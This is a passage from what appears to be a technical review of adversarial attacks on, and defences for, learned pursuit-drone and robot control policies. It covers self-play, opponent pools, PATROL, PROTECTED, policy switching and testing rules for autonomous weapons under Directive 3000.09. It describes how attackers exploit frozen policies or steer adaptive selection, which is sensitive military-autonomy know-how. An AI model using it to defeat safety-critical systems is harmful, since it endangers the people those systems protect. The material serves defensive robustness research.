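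Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that faces only opponents with its own style of play has little incentive to explore and can settle on a way of judging groups that fails on rings. They also found that, over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, so a faster way of generating varied attacks would allow many more rounds. It is not known whether enough rounds would eventually remove every weakness.

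### Training pursuers and evaders in turn

Developers of pursuit drones often include the opponent in training. Xiao and Feroskhan (2023), in *Learning Multi-Pursuit Evasion for Safe Targeted Navigation of Drones*, trained a runner drone to reach a box while two equally fast chasers tried to ram it. The runner first learned to reach the box alone. The two sides then took turns training, chasers first, each against a frozen version of the other. Training stopped once their success rates were within 10 percentage points of each other. They reached this point in the fifth stage after the solo one, when the runner succeeded 45% of the time and the chasers 55%.

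Xiao and Feroskhan treat this near-tie as an approximate Nash equilibrium, but a tie doesn't establish one. In the game with three exits, equilibrium play lets the evader escape two-thirds of the time, so their rule would reject the equilibrium. The rule would also accept a guard that always covers A against an evader that chooses A and B equally often, because they tie exactly, even though a new opponent could exploit either of them.

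The last stage is more informative because it is effectively an attack on the frozen runner. Chasers trained specifically against that runner stopped it 55% of the time. The sequence ends before a new runner is trained against the final chasers.

The researchers also tested different runners against different chasers. The table gives the share of simulated runs in which the runner reached the box.

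| Chasers | Runner trained against a simple chase rule | Hand-written runner | Runner trained in stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 94% | 99% | 95% |
| Simple chase rule | 30% | 67% | 44% |
| Learned by an earlier method | 11% | 78% | 45% |
| Trained in stages | 3% | 32% | 37% |

Staged training clearly helped against learned chasers. The runner trained only against the simple rule almost never got past the strongest chasers. But the hand-written runner outperformed the staged one in three of the four rows.

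The staged runner reached the box in 74 of 189 flights with small real drones. Its success depended heavily on where the chasers started. When they started 60° to either side of its straight path to the box, it succeeded in 17 of 23 flights, but when they started 15° or less from that path, it failed in all 30. A real opponent would start close to the path if it could, so an average over many starting positions overstates how safe the runner is.

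### Cycling and forgetting

Training each side against only the latest version of the other can leave unexpected weaknesses. *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* trained one net-carrying pursuer and one evader this way. Their average rewards levelled off after several cycles of adaptation and counter-adaptation, which the paper interprets as a sign that the two were approaching a Nash equilibrium.

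In the larger of two simulated arenas, the trained evader escaped the trained pursuer in 32% of episodes, while a drone that simply hovered escaped in 76%. The pair was far from an equilibrium, since the evader could have more than doubled its escape rate by hovering. A simple rule-based pursuer that flies straight at its target caught the hovering drone every time. The researchers think the trained pursuer had probably never faced a stationary target, because the evaders it trained with were always trying to get away.

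Tang and colleagues found similar forgetting in AgilePE, their one-against-one system. They tested a pursuer trained by ordinary self-play against the same scripted evader at several points in training. It kept the evader in its field of view 49% of the time after 1,000 training steps, 28% after 3,000, 58% after 15,000 and 42% after 30,000. Meanwhile, the evader it trained with stopped finding useful defences. By the end, the pursuer kept that evader in view more than 90% of the time, a figure that overstates its skill.

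### Pools of past opponents

The usual remedy is to save old versions and keep training against them. Fictitious self-play draws opponents from the pool at random, and prioritised fictitious self-play draws the harder ones more often. Gavin and Bronz used the second method for three pursuers and one evader. Each past evader e has a score ρ(e) between 0 and 1 that is higher if the current pursuers catch it sooner, and 0 if it escapes or a pursuer crashes. The chance of drawing e is

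(1 − ρ(e))² / Σ (1 − ρ(e′))²

where the sum runs over the whole pool. With three past evaders that score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the pursuers meet them in about 1%, 23% and 76% of these practice episodes. Only half of all episodes use this draw. The other half are against the latest evader, so that training also moves forward.

Each side trained for 5 billion simulated steps, which took about five and a half hours in total on one computer. Gavin and Bronz then played the finished policies against each other. Each cell in the table gives the catch rate over 10,000 simulated episodes.

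| Pursuers trained against | Scripted evader | Evader trained against the latest pursuers | Evader trained against a pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scripted evader | 65% | 23% | 4% |
| The latest evader | 69% | 51% | 23% |
| A pool of past evaders | 88% | 93% | 88% |

Pursuers trained against a script rarely caught the best evader and often crashed while chasing it, while pursuers trained with the pool reliably caught every evader they were tested against. However, the table doesn't include a new evader trained against the finished, frozen pursuers, which is the opponent an attacker would use.

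Exploitability depends on the best possible opponent, so it can't be measured by testing against a pool that contains only the opponents training happened to produce. Suppose every evader in a guard's pool left by exit A or B. A guard that covers each half the time catches 50% of them, compared with a third for an equilibrium guard, but it never catches an evader that uses C. Similarly, after nine rounds of repair, the Go program could beat the earlier adversaries in its training but lost four games in five to a new one.

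Prioritising difficult opponents can also create weaknesses. Tang and colleagues' final pursuer, trained with this prioritisation, kept every archived evader in view at least 82% of the time, but they report that agents trained this way became slightly more vulnerable to simple scripted behaviour. If the pool contains no easy opponents, the developer has to add some, such as a hovering drone.

### PATROL and its proof

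Guo and colleagues claim more for PATROL, their method of training towards equilibrium. It also uses a pool, this time of K pairs of policies, one for each player. In every round, it finds the pool member that does best against each policy and trains the policy against that opponent. With W(π₁, π₂) for the first player's expected return, the method tries to shrink

gap = W(u, π₂) − W(π₁, v)

where u is the strongest opponent in the pool for π₂, and v is the strongest for π₁. If the pool contained every possible policy, the gap would be the sum of the two policies' exploitabilities. A gap of zero would then mean an equilibrium.

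The proof covers zero-sum games in which two players move at the same time. It assumes that the expected return changes smoothly with the policies, that the learning rate (the size of each training step) stays within certain bounds, and that the pool is large enough to contain each policy's best response. Under these assumptions, training reaches an approximate equilibrium, with an error that shrinks as the estimates of expected return improve. The assumption about the pool is demanding, since finding a best response is what the attacker is trying to do, and the main experiments used only two pairs. Against one self-play opponent in You Shall Not Pass, a PATROL policy won 33% of contests when trained with one pair, 42% with two and 44% with three. This suggests that larger pools soon stop helping in ordinary play, but it doesn't show that two pairs include the best response.

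The experiments are still encouraging. PATROL reached the known equilibrium in all seven small test games, while the other methods converged for at most 5 of the 14 players. Guo and colleagues then trained new adversaries against finished policies in six harder games, including humanoid sumo, Pong and StarCraft II. Against ordinary self-play policies, the adversaries won more often than the victim's own training partner. Against PATROL's policies, they won less often on average, as one would expect near an equilibrium, and they stopped using strange postures. The four-legged sumo game showed little difference, probably because adversaries rarely succeed there.

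PATROL took about 1.8 times as long to train as self-play, a modest increase for a policy that will stay in service for years. The adversaries failed, but this is evidence of robustness only against the two attack methods in the main tests.

Guo and colleagues do not promise any particular win rate. They also say that the guarantee does not carry over to turn-based games, and they leave team games to future work. The proof therefore does not cover an encirclement team, although the team's developer could still use the training method.

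### Capture whatever the evader does

Some pursuit rules need no training and guarantee capture however the evader moves. In one example, three pursuers and one evader move on a flat surface at the same top speed, with the evader inside the pursuers' triangle. Each pursuer matches the part of the evader's velocity perpendicular to the line between them and uses the rest of its speed to close in, so the direction from the evader to each pursuer never changes.

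If the evader runs at full speed at an angle θ to the direction of a pursuer, the distance between the two shrinks at a rate of

2v · cos θ if θ is less than 90°, and 0 otherwise

The distance between the evader and each pursuer never grows. If the pursuers are evenly spaced, any direction the evader takes lies within 60° of one of them, so at least one distance shrinks at the pursuers' speed or faster. Moving slower does not help the evader. If three pursuers each start 10 metres away and fly at 5 metres per second, the three distances add up to 30 metres and the total falls by at least 5 metres every second, so they catch the evader within 6 seconds.

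An attacker gains nothing by studying this rule. The attacker can know it in full, practise against it for years and still be caught, as long as the assumptions hold:

| Assumption | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|
| The evader starts inside the triangle | It can pick a direction that leads away from all the pursuers, and never be caught |
| The pursuers are at least as fast as the evader | It can outrun the closing pursuers in some directions |
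| Each pursuer knows the evader's velocity at every moment | The pursuer copies the wrong sideways movement and drifts off line |
| All can change velocity instantly, and nothing is in the way | Sharp turns and obstacles open gaps |
| There are at least three pursuers, or four in three dimensions | Some direction is always open |

The assumption that fails most often in the encirclement studies is about speed. A pursuer moving at speed v can cut off a faster evader moving in a straight line at speed s only if the evader's course is within arcsin(v/s) of the direction to the pursuer. With TERL's speeds of 3.0 metres per second for pursuers and 3.5 for evaders, that angle is 59°, so each pursuer covers 118° and three cover at most 354°. If the pursuers must touch the evader, they need a fourth to block every straight escape. Even four would not guarantee capture, because a faster evader can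 change course.

Delay also causes error in the pursuit. Tang and colleagues model a 45-millisecond delay before a drone's thrust responds. If an evader moving sideways at 5 metres per second reversed instantly, a pursuer copying it with that delay would end up 45 centimetres off line. A real evader cannot reverse instantly, so the error would be smaller, but repeated turns could add to it unless the pursuer corrects its course. The proof can still hold with some error if the pursuers carry nets that catch at a distance.

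Learned policies exist largely because these assumptions fail for agile drones, and the rules then perform badly. In Gavin and Bronz's simulations, a proportional-navigation rule designed for fast interception caught the pool-trained evader in 3% of episodes. In 70%, at least one pursuer had a crash that did not involve the evader, partly because the rule ignored the arena's boundaries and teammates. Combining the rule with collision avoidance raised the catch rate to 20%. Neither rule had a guarantee for this setting. A guarantee gives a developer a list of conditions to check before launch, which a catch rate does not.

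### What a failed attack can establish

After training, a developer can freeze the policy and attack it one last time before release. If the attack succeeds, the developer has a specific fault to fix, but a failed attack is harder to interpret.

If a trained adversary loses all of 300 independent encounters with a policy, its true win rate against that policy is below 1% with 95% confidence. This result applies only to that adversary in the simulator used for the test. More encounters would make the estimate more precise, but would not show how the policy performs against other adversaries.

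The search for exploits can also fail. In three of the nine rounds that Tseng and colleagues ran, the adversary did relatively badly against the latest version of the Go program, which made those versions look robust. But the adversary from the last round beat every version, even when the program searched deeply. The researchers concluded that the three earlier adversaries had got stuck in training.

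A search is less likely to miss an exploit if it is repeated from different starting points. Tseng and colleagues found the two-stone trick by starting from an early version of the ring adversary, before it had fully specialised, while searches that started from later versions found more rings. Running the same attack on a policy with a known weakness also helps. If the attack cannot beat that policy either, its failure against the new one is little evidence that the new policy is secure. Guo and colleagues made this comparison by attacking PATROL and self-play policies with identical settings.

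Developers should also keep some adversaries out of training and test the policy against them, because success against opponents it has practised on is weak evidence that it will handle new ones. The tests should include simple scripted opponents too, such as a drone that hovers. Few people would think to train an adversary to hover, and an adversary whose training starts from an aggressive evader may never try it.

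A useful report of a failed attack would state the method, the number of independent starts, the amount of training and what the attacker could see. Tseng and colleagues found that attacks using 5% or 6% as much computing as the victim's training were enough to beat hardened Go programs at 512 visits, so a test that stops at 1% would be weak evidence that a policy is hard to exploit. The developer can also give the test adversary access that an outsider would lack, such as the victim's weights or the exact state of the simulator. If that adversary fails after a long search, an outsider with less information and a similar computing budget will probably find the policy hard to beat too, though a lucky start or a new method could still succeed.

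## Changing a deployed policy: updates, ensembles and limited adaptation

A policy that passes every test before release may still have a weakness that nobody found, and if the policy never changes, attackers have unlimited time to look for it. Letting the policy learn freely in the field gives attackers less time but lets them influence what it learns. There are several options between these extremes.

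| Arrangement | What the attacker must now do | New risk |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the policy at intervals | Find a weakness and use it before the next version arrives | Poisoned flight records can affect the next version |
| Draw at random from a pool of policies | Find a tactic that works against most of the pool | Teammates that draw different policies may not work well together |
| Favour the policies in the pool that have done best lately | Find a tactic that beats every policy, or manipulate the choice | Decoys and false rewards can shift the choice |
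| Keep the policy frozen but correct its commands | Exploit the frozen decisions, or mislead the correction | The robot may correct for a change that has already ended |
| Keep fine-tuning the weights | Keep practising as the policy changes | Poisoning, and weights that nobody has tested |

### Three defences against trained evaders

Ma and colleagues tested three defences against SUB-PLAY, their method of training evaders against a frozen pursuit team. They ran these tests in the same two-dimensional simulations as the attack.

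The attack still worked after the pursuers went through five rounds of adversarial retraining. The researchers explain that retraining is not guaranteed to bring a team closer to an equilibrium, so it may only move the weakness.

They also gave the pursuers a policy ensemble, a pool from which the team selects its policy. The table shows how much this changed the attack's effectiveness, where −100% would mean the attack failed completely. Each row covers ten settings that differ in what the evaders could see.

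| Contest | Attacker practised against every policy | Attacker practised against a third of them: average | Attacker practised against a third of them: range |
|---|---|---|---|
| One evader, three pursuers | −0.29% to +0.02% | −15% | −30% to −3% |
| Two evaders, three pursuers | −0.28% to +0.04% | −10% | −37% to +4% |
| Three evaders, three pursuers | −0.04% to +0.14% | −12% | −43% to +10% |

An attacker who could practise against the whole pool lost almost none of the attack's effect. One who had practised against only a third of the pool lost about 13% on average, but the loss was more than 30% in four of the 30 settings, and in four others the attack became slightly stronger.

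The third defence was to keep fine-tuning the pursuers' weights during deployment, which requires fewer resources than training several policies. It reduced the attack's effect only to a limited degree. Ma and colleagues infer that the fine-tuned policies remained too similar to the originals.

These results weaken the idea that frozen parameters are the root of the problem. The attack still worked after fine-tuning changed the deployed weights, and when the ensemble varied which policy the evaders met. Ma and colleagues conclude from the ensemble test that their attack does not depend on a frozen victim. The pursuers' weakness came from their training.

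The tests covered one attack in two simple simulated worlds, so they don't rule out that larger changes would work.

### When a pool of policies helps

A pool with fixed selection odds is itself a fixed strategy, so an attacker can train against it as against a single policy. Suppose the deployer draws policy π_i with probability w_i before each encounter. With V(π, μ) for the attacker's expected return, as before,

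max_μ Σ_i w_i V(π_i, μ) ≤ Σ_i w_i max_μ V(π_i, μ)

The left side is the most an attacker can get by using one tactic against the whole pool. The right side is what the attacker could get by recognising each policy and using the best tactic against it. A hidden draw therefore never does worse than the pool's members do on average when each faces its own best opponent, and it does better only if the members have different weaknesses.

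The example of the guard drone and the building with three exits shows the difference. In the table, the guard picks one policy at random from the pool each night, with equal odds.

| Policies in the pool, with their chances of covering A, B and C | Escape rate if the draw is hidden | Escape rate if the evader knows the draw |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and the same preferences rotated among the exits | 0.67 | 0.80 |
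| Always A, always B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Always A, always B, always C | 0.67 | 1.00 |

A pool of three copies of one policy is no better than a single copy, and a pool of "always A" and "always B" is useless because neither policy covers C. The rotated pool reaches the equilibrium escape rate of two-thirds, even though each policy in it is exploitable on its own.

SUB-PLAY's results resemble the row with three copies. For each contest, the researchers trained three pursuit teams that differed only in their random starting points. If these formed the pool, the teams probably shared many habits, and all of them may struggle to catch an evader that races to the edge of the map. Ma and colleagues recommend making the pool more diverse, replacing its members periodically and varying when the team switches, but they did not test these measures.

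In a long chase, an evader may recognise the policy from the pursuers' first moves, which brings its results closer to the last column. Switching policies during the chase would make recognition harder, but pursuers that learned to act together would have to switch together. They would need a radio signal or a shared schedule that the evader can't predict.

A diverse pool also takes a long time to train. Each of Ma and colleagues' pursuit teams took 32 hours, so a pool of five would take about 160 hours on the same hardware, before any testing.

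### Shifting weight among prepared policies

A deployer can also choose between policies based on results. *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes PROTECTED, a system that prepares several policies in simulation and, after deployment, adjusts the odds of using each one without changing the neural networks' weights.

PROTECTED is a defence against an attacker that falsifies what the robot observes, within a fixed limit, rather than one that acts as an opponent in the same space. Earlier defences trained one policy for the worst possible attack, which made it too cautious when attacks were weak or absent. PROTECTED is designed to perform well against the worst attack, against weaker ones, and when there is no attack.

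Before each episode, the robot draws a policy π with probability ω(π). Afterwards it records the total reward R and estimates how good each policy is:

R̂(π) = R / ω(π) if the robot used π, and 0 otherwise

The next probability of each policy is proportional to

e^(η × the sum of its estimates so far)

where η controls how fast the odds change. Dividing by ω(π) makes up for policies that the robot seldom tries. For example, suppose the robot has two policies with equal odds and earns a reward of 0.6 with one of them. That policy's estimate is 1.2 and the other's is 0. With η = 0.1, the odds become 53% to 47%.

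The method limits the robot's regret. Liu and colleagues prove that no efficient method can keep regret small compared with every possible policy, so they compare only with a small pool. For K policies and T episodes of H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, the expected regret per episode is at most

2H · √(K · ln K / T) + δ

δ is the most the robot could lose because the pool lacks a better policy. With five policies, the first part of the bound falls from 20% of the highest possible reward after 800 episodes to 10% after about 3,200.

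The pool must be small without leaving a large gap in performance, so PROTECTED builds it one policy at a time. Each round, it looks for a policy that does much better against some attack than any mixture of the policies already in the pool. It stops when no new policy would improve on the pool by more than δ. In theory this process always ends, but some problems need an enormous pool. One constructed example with only two states and two actions needs at least 2^H policies to come close to the best result.

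The implemented version solves an easier problem whose answer can be too low. It could therefore stop before the pool is good enough, and the value of δ in the guarantee does not strictly apply to it.

The researchers tested a pool of five policies on four simulated walking or running robots. The table compares the pool's average reward with that of WocaR, a single robust policy which was the strongest earlier method in most tests.

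| Robot | WocaR, no attack | PROTECTED, no attack | WocaR, strongest attack | PROTECTED, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,616 | 3,652 | 2,579 | 2,896 |
| Walker | 4,156 | 6,319 | 2,722 | 5,803 |
| Half-cheetah | 6,032 | 7,095 | 4,269 | 4,411 |
| Ant | 5,596 | 5,769 | 3,164 | 4,312 |

PROTECTED did better in all of these comparisons, but under the strongest attack its lead on the hopper and the half-cheetah was smaller than the variation between its own episodes. On the half-cheetah, WocaR did slightly better against another learned attack. PROTECTED took about twice as long to train as the earlier methods. A pool of three policies did nearly as well as a pool of five, which suggests that the enormous pools in the theory are rarely needed in practice.

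The robots found the best policy within 800 episodes. A fleet of 100 drones, each with one encounter a week, would need eight weeks to gather that many, even if the drones pooled their results. During that time, an attacker could keep using a tactic that only some of the policies resist.

To defeat the pool itself, an attacker has to find an attack ν that does well even against the member best suited to resist it:

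min over ν of the largest J(π_i, ν) in the pool

where J is the robot's expected reward. This is harder than beating one policy, but Liu and colleagues point out that existing attack methods can already be adapted to it.

A capable attacker could also manipulate the odds by behaving mildly until the robot favours a policy with a known weakness, and then exploiting that weakness. Decoys misled the learning guard in the same way, although here the attacker can only steer the robot towards policies that the developer has already tested. In one test on the ant, the attacker alternated between its strongest attack and none, and PROTECTED still earned more on average than the single policies. But this attacker switched on a schedule or at random, so the test did not cover one that waits for the robot to favour a weak policy.

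### Switching policies when the sensors lie

*Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction* (Panda and Guo, 2025) applies a similar idea to a simulated drone that must reach a goal without coming too close to moving obstacles. The drone gets the positions of other aircraft from their radio broadcasts, which an attacker can falsify.

The researchers trained one standard policy and four robust ones. While a robust policy trained, an adversary controlled part of its action:

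action = (1 − α) × policy's choice + α × adversary's choice

The four policies used α = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The policy with α = 0.3 usually performed best under attack, but the policy with α = 0.2 did better at one intermediate attack strength.

The drone chooses among the five policies with discounted Thompson sampling. It keeps a success score S_k and a failure score F_k for each policy k. To choose a policy, it draws a random number for each from a probability distribution based on these scores and uses the policy with the highest number. The drone usually picks a policy with a good record, but by chance it sometimes retries one with a short record.

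After each choice, the drone multiplies every score by 0.8 and then adds the new result to the record of the policy it used. Older results fade quickly, so S_k + F_k never exceeds about 5, excluding the starting values. The drone therefore adapts fast when the attack changes, but a few misleading results can also change its choice.

Each policy has a network that estimates future reward, and the researchers measured the distance d_k by which an attack shifted policy k's estimates. The chance of recording a success for that policy is proportional to d_min / d_k, where d_min is the smallest distance for any policy. To calculate these distances, the researchers simulated attacks on observations that they knew to be true. A drone under a real attack receives only the false observation, so it would need another way to judge its policies.

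Panda and Guo trained the policies with one moving obstacle and tested them with four, over 100 episodes. Against an attacker that calculated harmful changes to the drone's observations, switching raised the average reward by 50%. It increased the number of flights without a conflict by about 10% over another robust method but by only about 5% over ordinary adversarial training, which gave more consistent numbers of conflicts. The drone also stayed close to its route when the attacker added a small random error to the drone's position at every step.

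The researchers also call the system antifragile, meaning that it improves under attack. Their proof takes an inequality between two quantities and concludes that the quantities' rates of change obey the same inequality, which doesn't follow. The evidence for the method therefore rests on the simulation, in which neither attacker practised against the switching rule. An attacker that did could look for a manoeuvre or false signal that makes the drone choose badly at a critical moment.

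### Correcting commands around a frozen policy

Some of the newest methods leave the policy frozen and adapt only how the robot carries out its decisions. *RoboAda* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this for robot arms whose motors have weakened or whose loads are heavier than they look. In these cases the policy's plan is usually still right, but the arm doesn't move as far as planned.

RoboAda uses a model of the original robot to calculate which command would have produced the observed movement. If a command of 1 moves the robot as a command of 0.5 would have moved the original, the robot now responds at half strength. To avoid reacting to noise, RoboAda compares three explanations: nothing has changed, every command needs the same scaling and offset, or the change depends on the robot's situation, such as whether it is holding something.

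Suppose explanation m has weight w_m and predicts that a command x has the effect a_m · x + b_m. If RoboAda were certain of these values, it would carry out a planned movement p with the command

x = Σ w_m a_m (p − b_m) / Σ w_m a_m²

If RoboAda put all its weight on the explanation that the robot responds at half strength, it would double the command. If it split the weight equally between that explanation and no change, it would increase the command by only 20%. RoboAda also limits every command to the robot's normal range.

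The researchers tested five frozen policies in simulation with 11 kinds of physical change. The average success rate rose from 27.8% to 62.9%, and policies on an unchanged robot stayed within 4 percentage points of their original success rate.

*Principal Steering Subspaces for Online Adaptation of Frozen Generative Robot Policies* (Ni, Zhao and Song, 2026) instead changes what the policy decides. Its policies turn random numbers into movements, and a small learned controller chooses some of those numbers. In three simulated tasks, the controller set only the 8 of 28 directions that affected the movement most and left the rest random. The controller learns from practice, and the system updates itself while a person resets the scene after each attempt.

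A humanoid robot put a screwdriver in its place in 2 of 10 attempts with the frozen policy and in 6 of 10 after this training. With so few attempts, an improvement at least that large would happen by chance about 8% of the time even if the training had no effect.

These tests involved faults, loads, random pushes and unfamiliar tasks, but no opponent trying to make the robot fail. Correcting commands would do little against the attacks on pursuit teams, because in those attacks the drones accurately carry out a wrong plan. RoboAda is designed to preserve the plan, so an attacker who has studied the frozen policy can still predict its decisions.

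An opponent could also exploit the correction itself. Someone who pulls steadily on a robot's arm might make RoboAda compensate, then let go and cause the arm to overshoot. RoboAda reduces the weight of old evidence by 40% after each short sequence of commands, so the error should fade after a few sequences. Its designers limited the harm by restricting it to a few explanations and bounding its commands. Ni and colleagues' controller can learn more because it adapts to whatever result the operator rewards, but it can only choose among movements that the frozen policy can produce.

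### What testing rules demand of a change

Any change to a deployed policy may invalidate earlier tests. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, partly addresses this problem for American weapons. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has chosen. It does not cover unarmed robots and drones.

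The directive requires tests that give enough confidence that a weapon will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". An opponent that trains against a frozen policy fits that description, so a test against a few scripted evaders would be weak evidence of compliance. But the directive does not specify how capable the test opponents must be or how long they should train.

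After the initial operational tests, developers must test further changes to make sure that critical safety features still work. They should use automated tools and simulation whenever feasible, and any new operating state needs additional tests suited to it. The Department also wants proof that the developer can quickly reprogram the system on new data. Before a new autonomous weapon enters service, senior officials must normally verify that engineers can correct unintended behaviour fast enough.

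These requirements favour a policy that stays fixed between tests but is easy to replace. They are hard to reconcile with a policy that changes after every flight, although the directive has no separate rule for weapons that learn in service.

A modified autonomous weapon also needs a new senior review if it differs so much from the approved version that the old approval no longer covers it. Three top officials must approve it before formal development and again before it enters service. The difference may be in the algorithms, missions, environments or targets, or in the countermeasures that the Department expects from adversaries. A developer who repairs a newly discovered weakness could therefore need a review because opponents have learned new countermeasures, even if the repair is small.

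The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Some weapons are exempt from the review but must still be tested, including operator-supervised systems that defend bases against sudden or massed attacks by drones or missiles.

The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons may have changed since 2023. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg story, reports that a presidential memorandum in early June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. The English version, NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, reports that military targeting doctrine had already changed in April to envision AI systems that start actions while people monitor them. The scope of the rules is also disputed. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions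 Don't Need an Overhaul*, calls the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means a critical gap.

A developer could reduce the need for repeated approval by submitting a whole pool of policies and its switching rule as one system, so that switching is part of the approved behaviour. But five policies take five times as many tests as one, and if the team can switch during a chase, the 20 possible changes from one policy to another also need testing. If four drones choose among the five policies independently, the team has 5⁴ = 625 possible combinations. Testing each in 300 simulated encounters, enough to rule out a 1% win rate for one opponent, would take 187,500 encounters, which is feasible in a simulator but not on a test range.

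A rule that updates the weights in flight has no such list of combinations. The tester would have to show that no sequence of experiences an opponent could arrange leads to a dangerous policy, which is much harder than testing a finished policy. If the system can adapt only within limits, such as RoboAda's bounds on commands, the tester can at least try the extreme cases.

### Updating faster than an attacker can learn

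Updates help most when they arrive before the attacker has learned enough to exploit the current version. Let L be the time an attacker needs to find a weakness, U the time between updates, r the number of encounters per week and g the attacker's extra success per encounter. If an update removes the weakness with probability q but leaves a new one of the same size, the attacker's average gain per week is

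g · r · (1 − qL/U), as long as U is at least L

For the fleet of 100 guard drones that favour exit A, L is two weeks, r is 100 and g is 0.133. The table gives the extra escapes over half a year.

| Time between updates | Every update removes the weakness | Half of the updates remove it |
|---|---|---|
| 26 weeks | 320 | 333 |
| 13 weeks | 293 | 320 |
| 4 weeks | 173 | 260 |
| 2 weeks | 0 | 173 |

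Updating four times a year instead of twice prevents less than a tenth of the extra escapes. The benefit becomes large only when the interval between updates approaches the attacker's learning time, and only if the updates change the behaviour that the attacker exploits. SUB-PLAY's fine-tuning test and the long-lived weakness in KataGo suggest that many updates will not change that behaviour.

Learning to beat a pursuit policy would take longer. SUB-PLAY's evaders needed about 800 chases, which would take eight weeks at the same rate for an attacker who can only meet the fleet in service. An attacker with a working copy of the pursuers in a simulator would need less than an hour, and no realistic update schedule is that fast. Frequent updates will therefore protect products on open sale less than they would protect a military system that opponents rarely meet.

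A deployer could also replace the policy when losses rise, rather than on a fixed schedule. The fleet of 100 guards can detect the extra escapes in about half a week if the owners share their results. If they then switch to a policy they have already tested and kept secret, the attacker gains only about 7 extra escapes before having to start again. Each cycle lasts about two and a half weeks, so half a year would require about ten reserve policies with different weaknesses and allow about 70 extra escapes instead of 320. An attacker who expects this could exploit the weakness less often to keep the escape rate below the level that triggers a switch.
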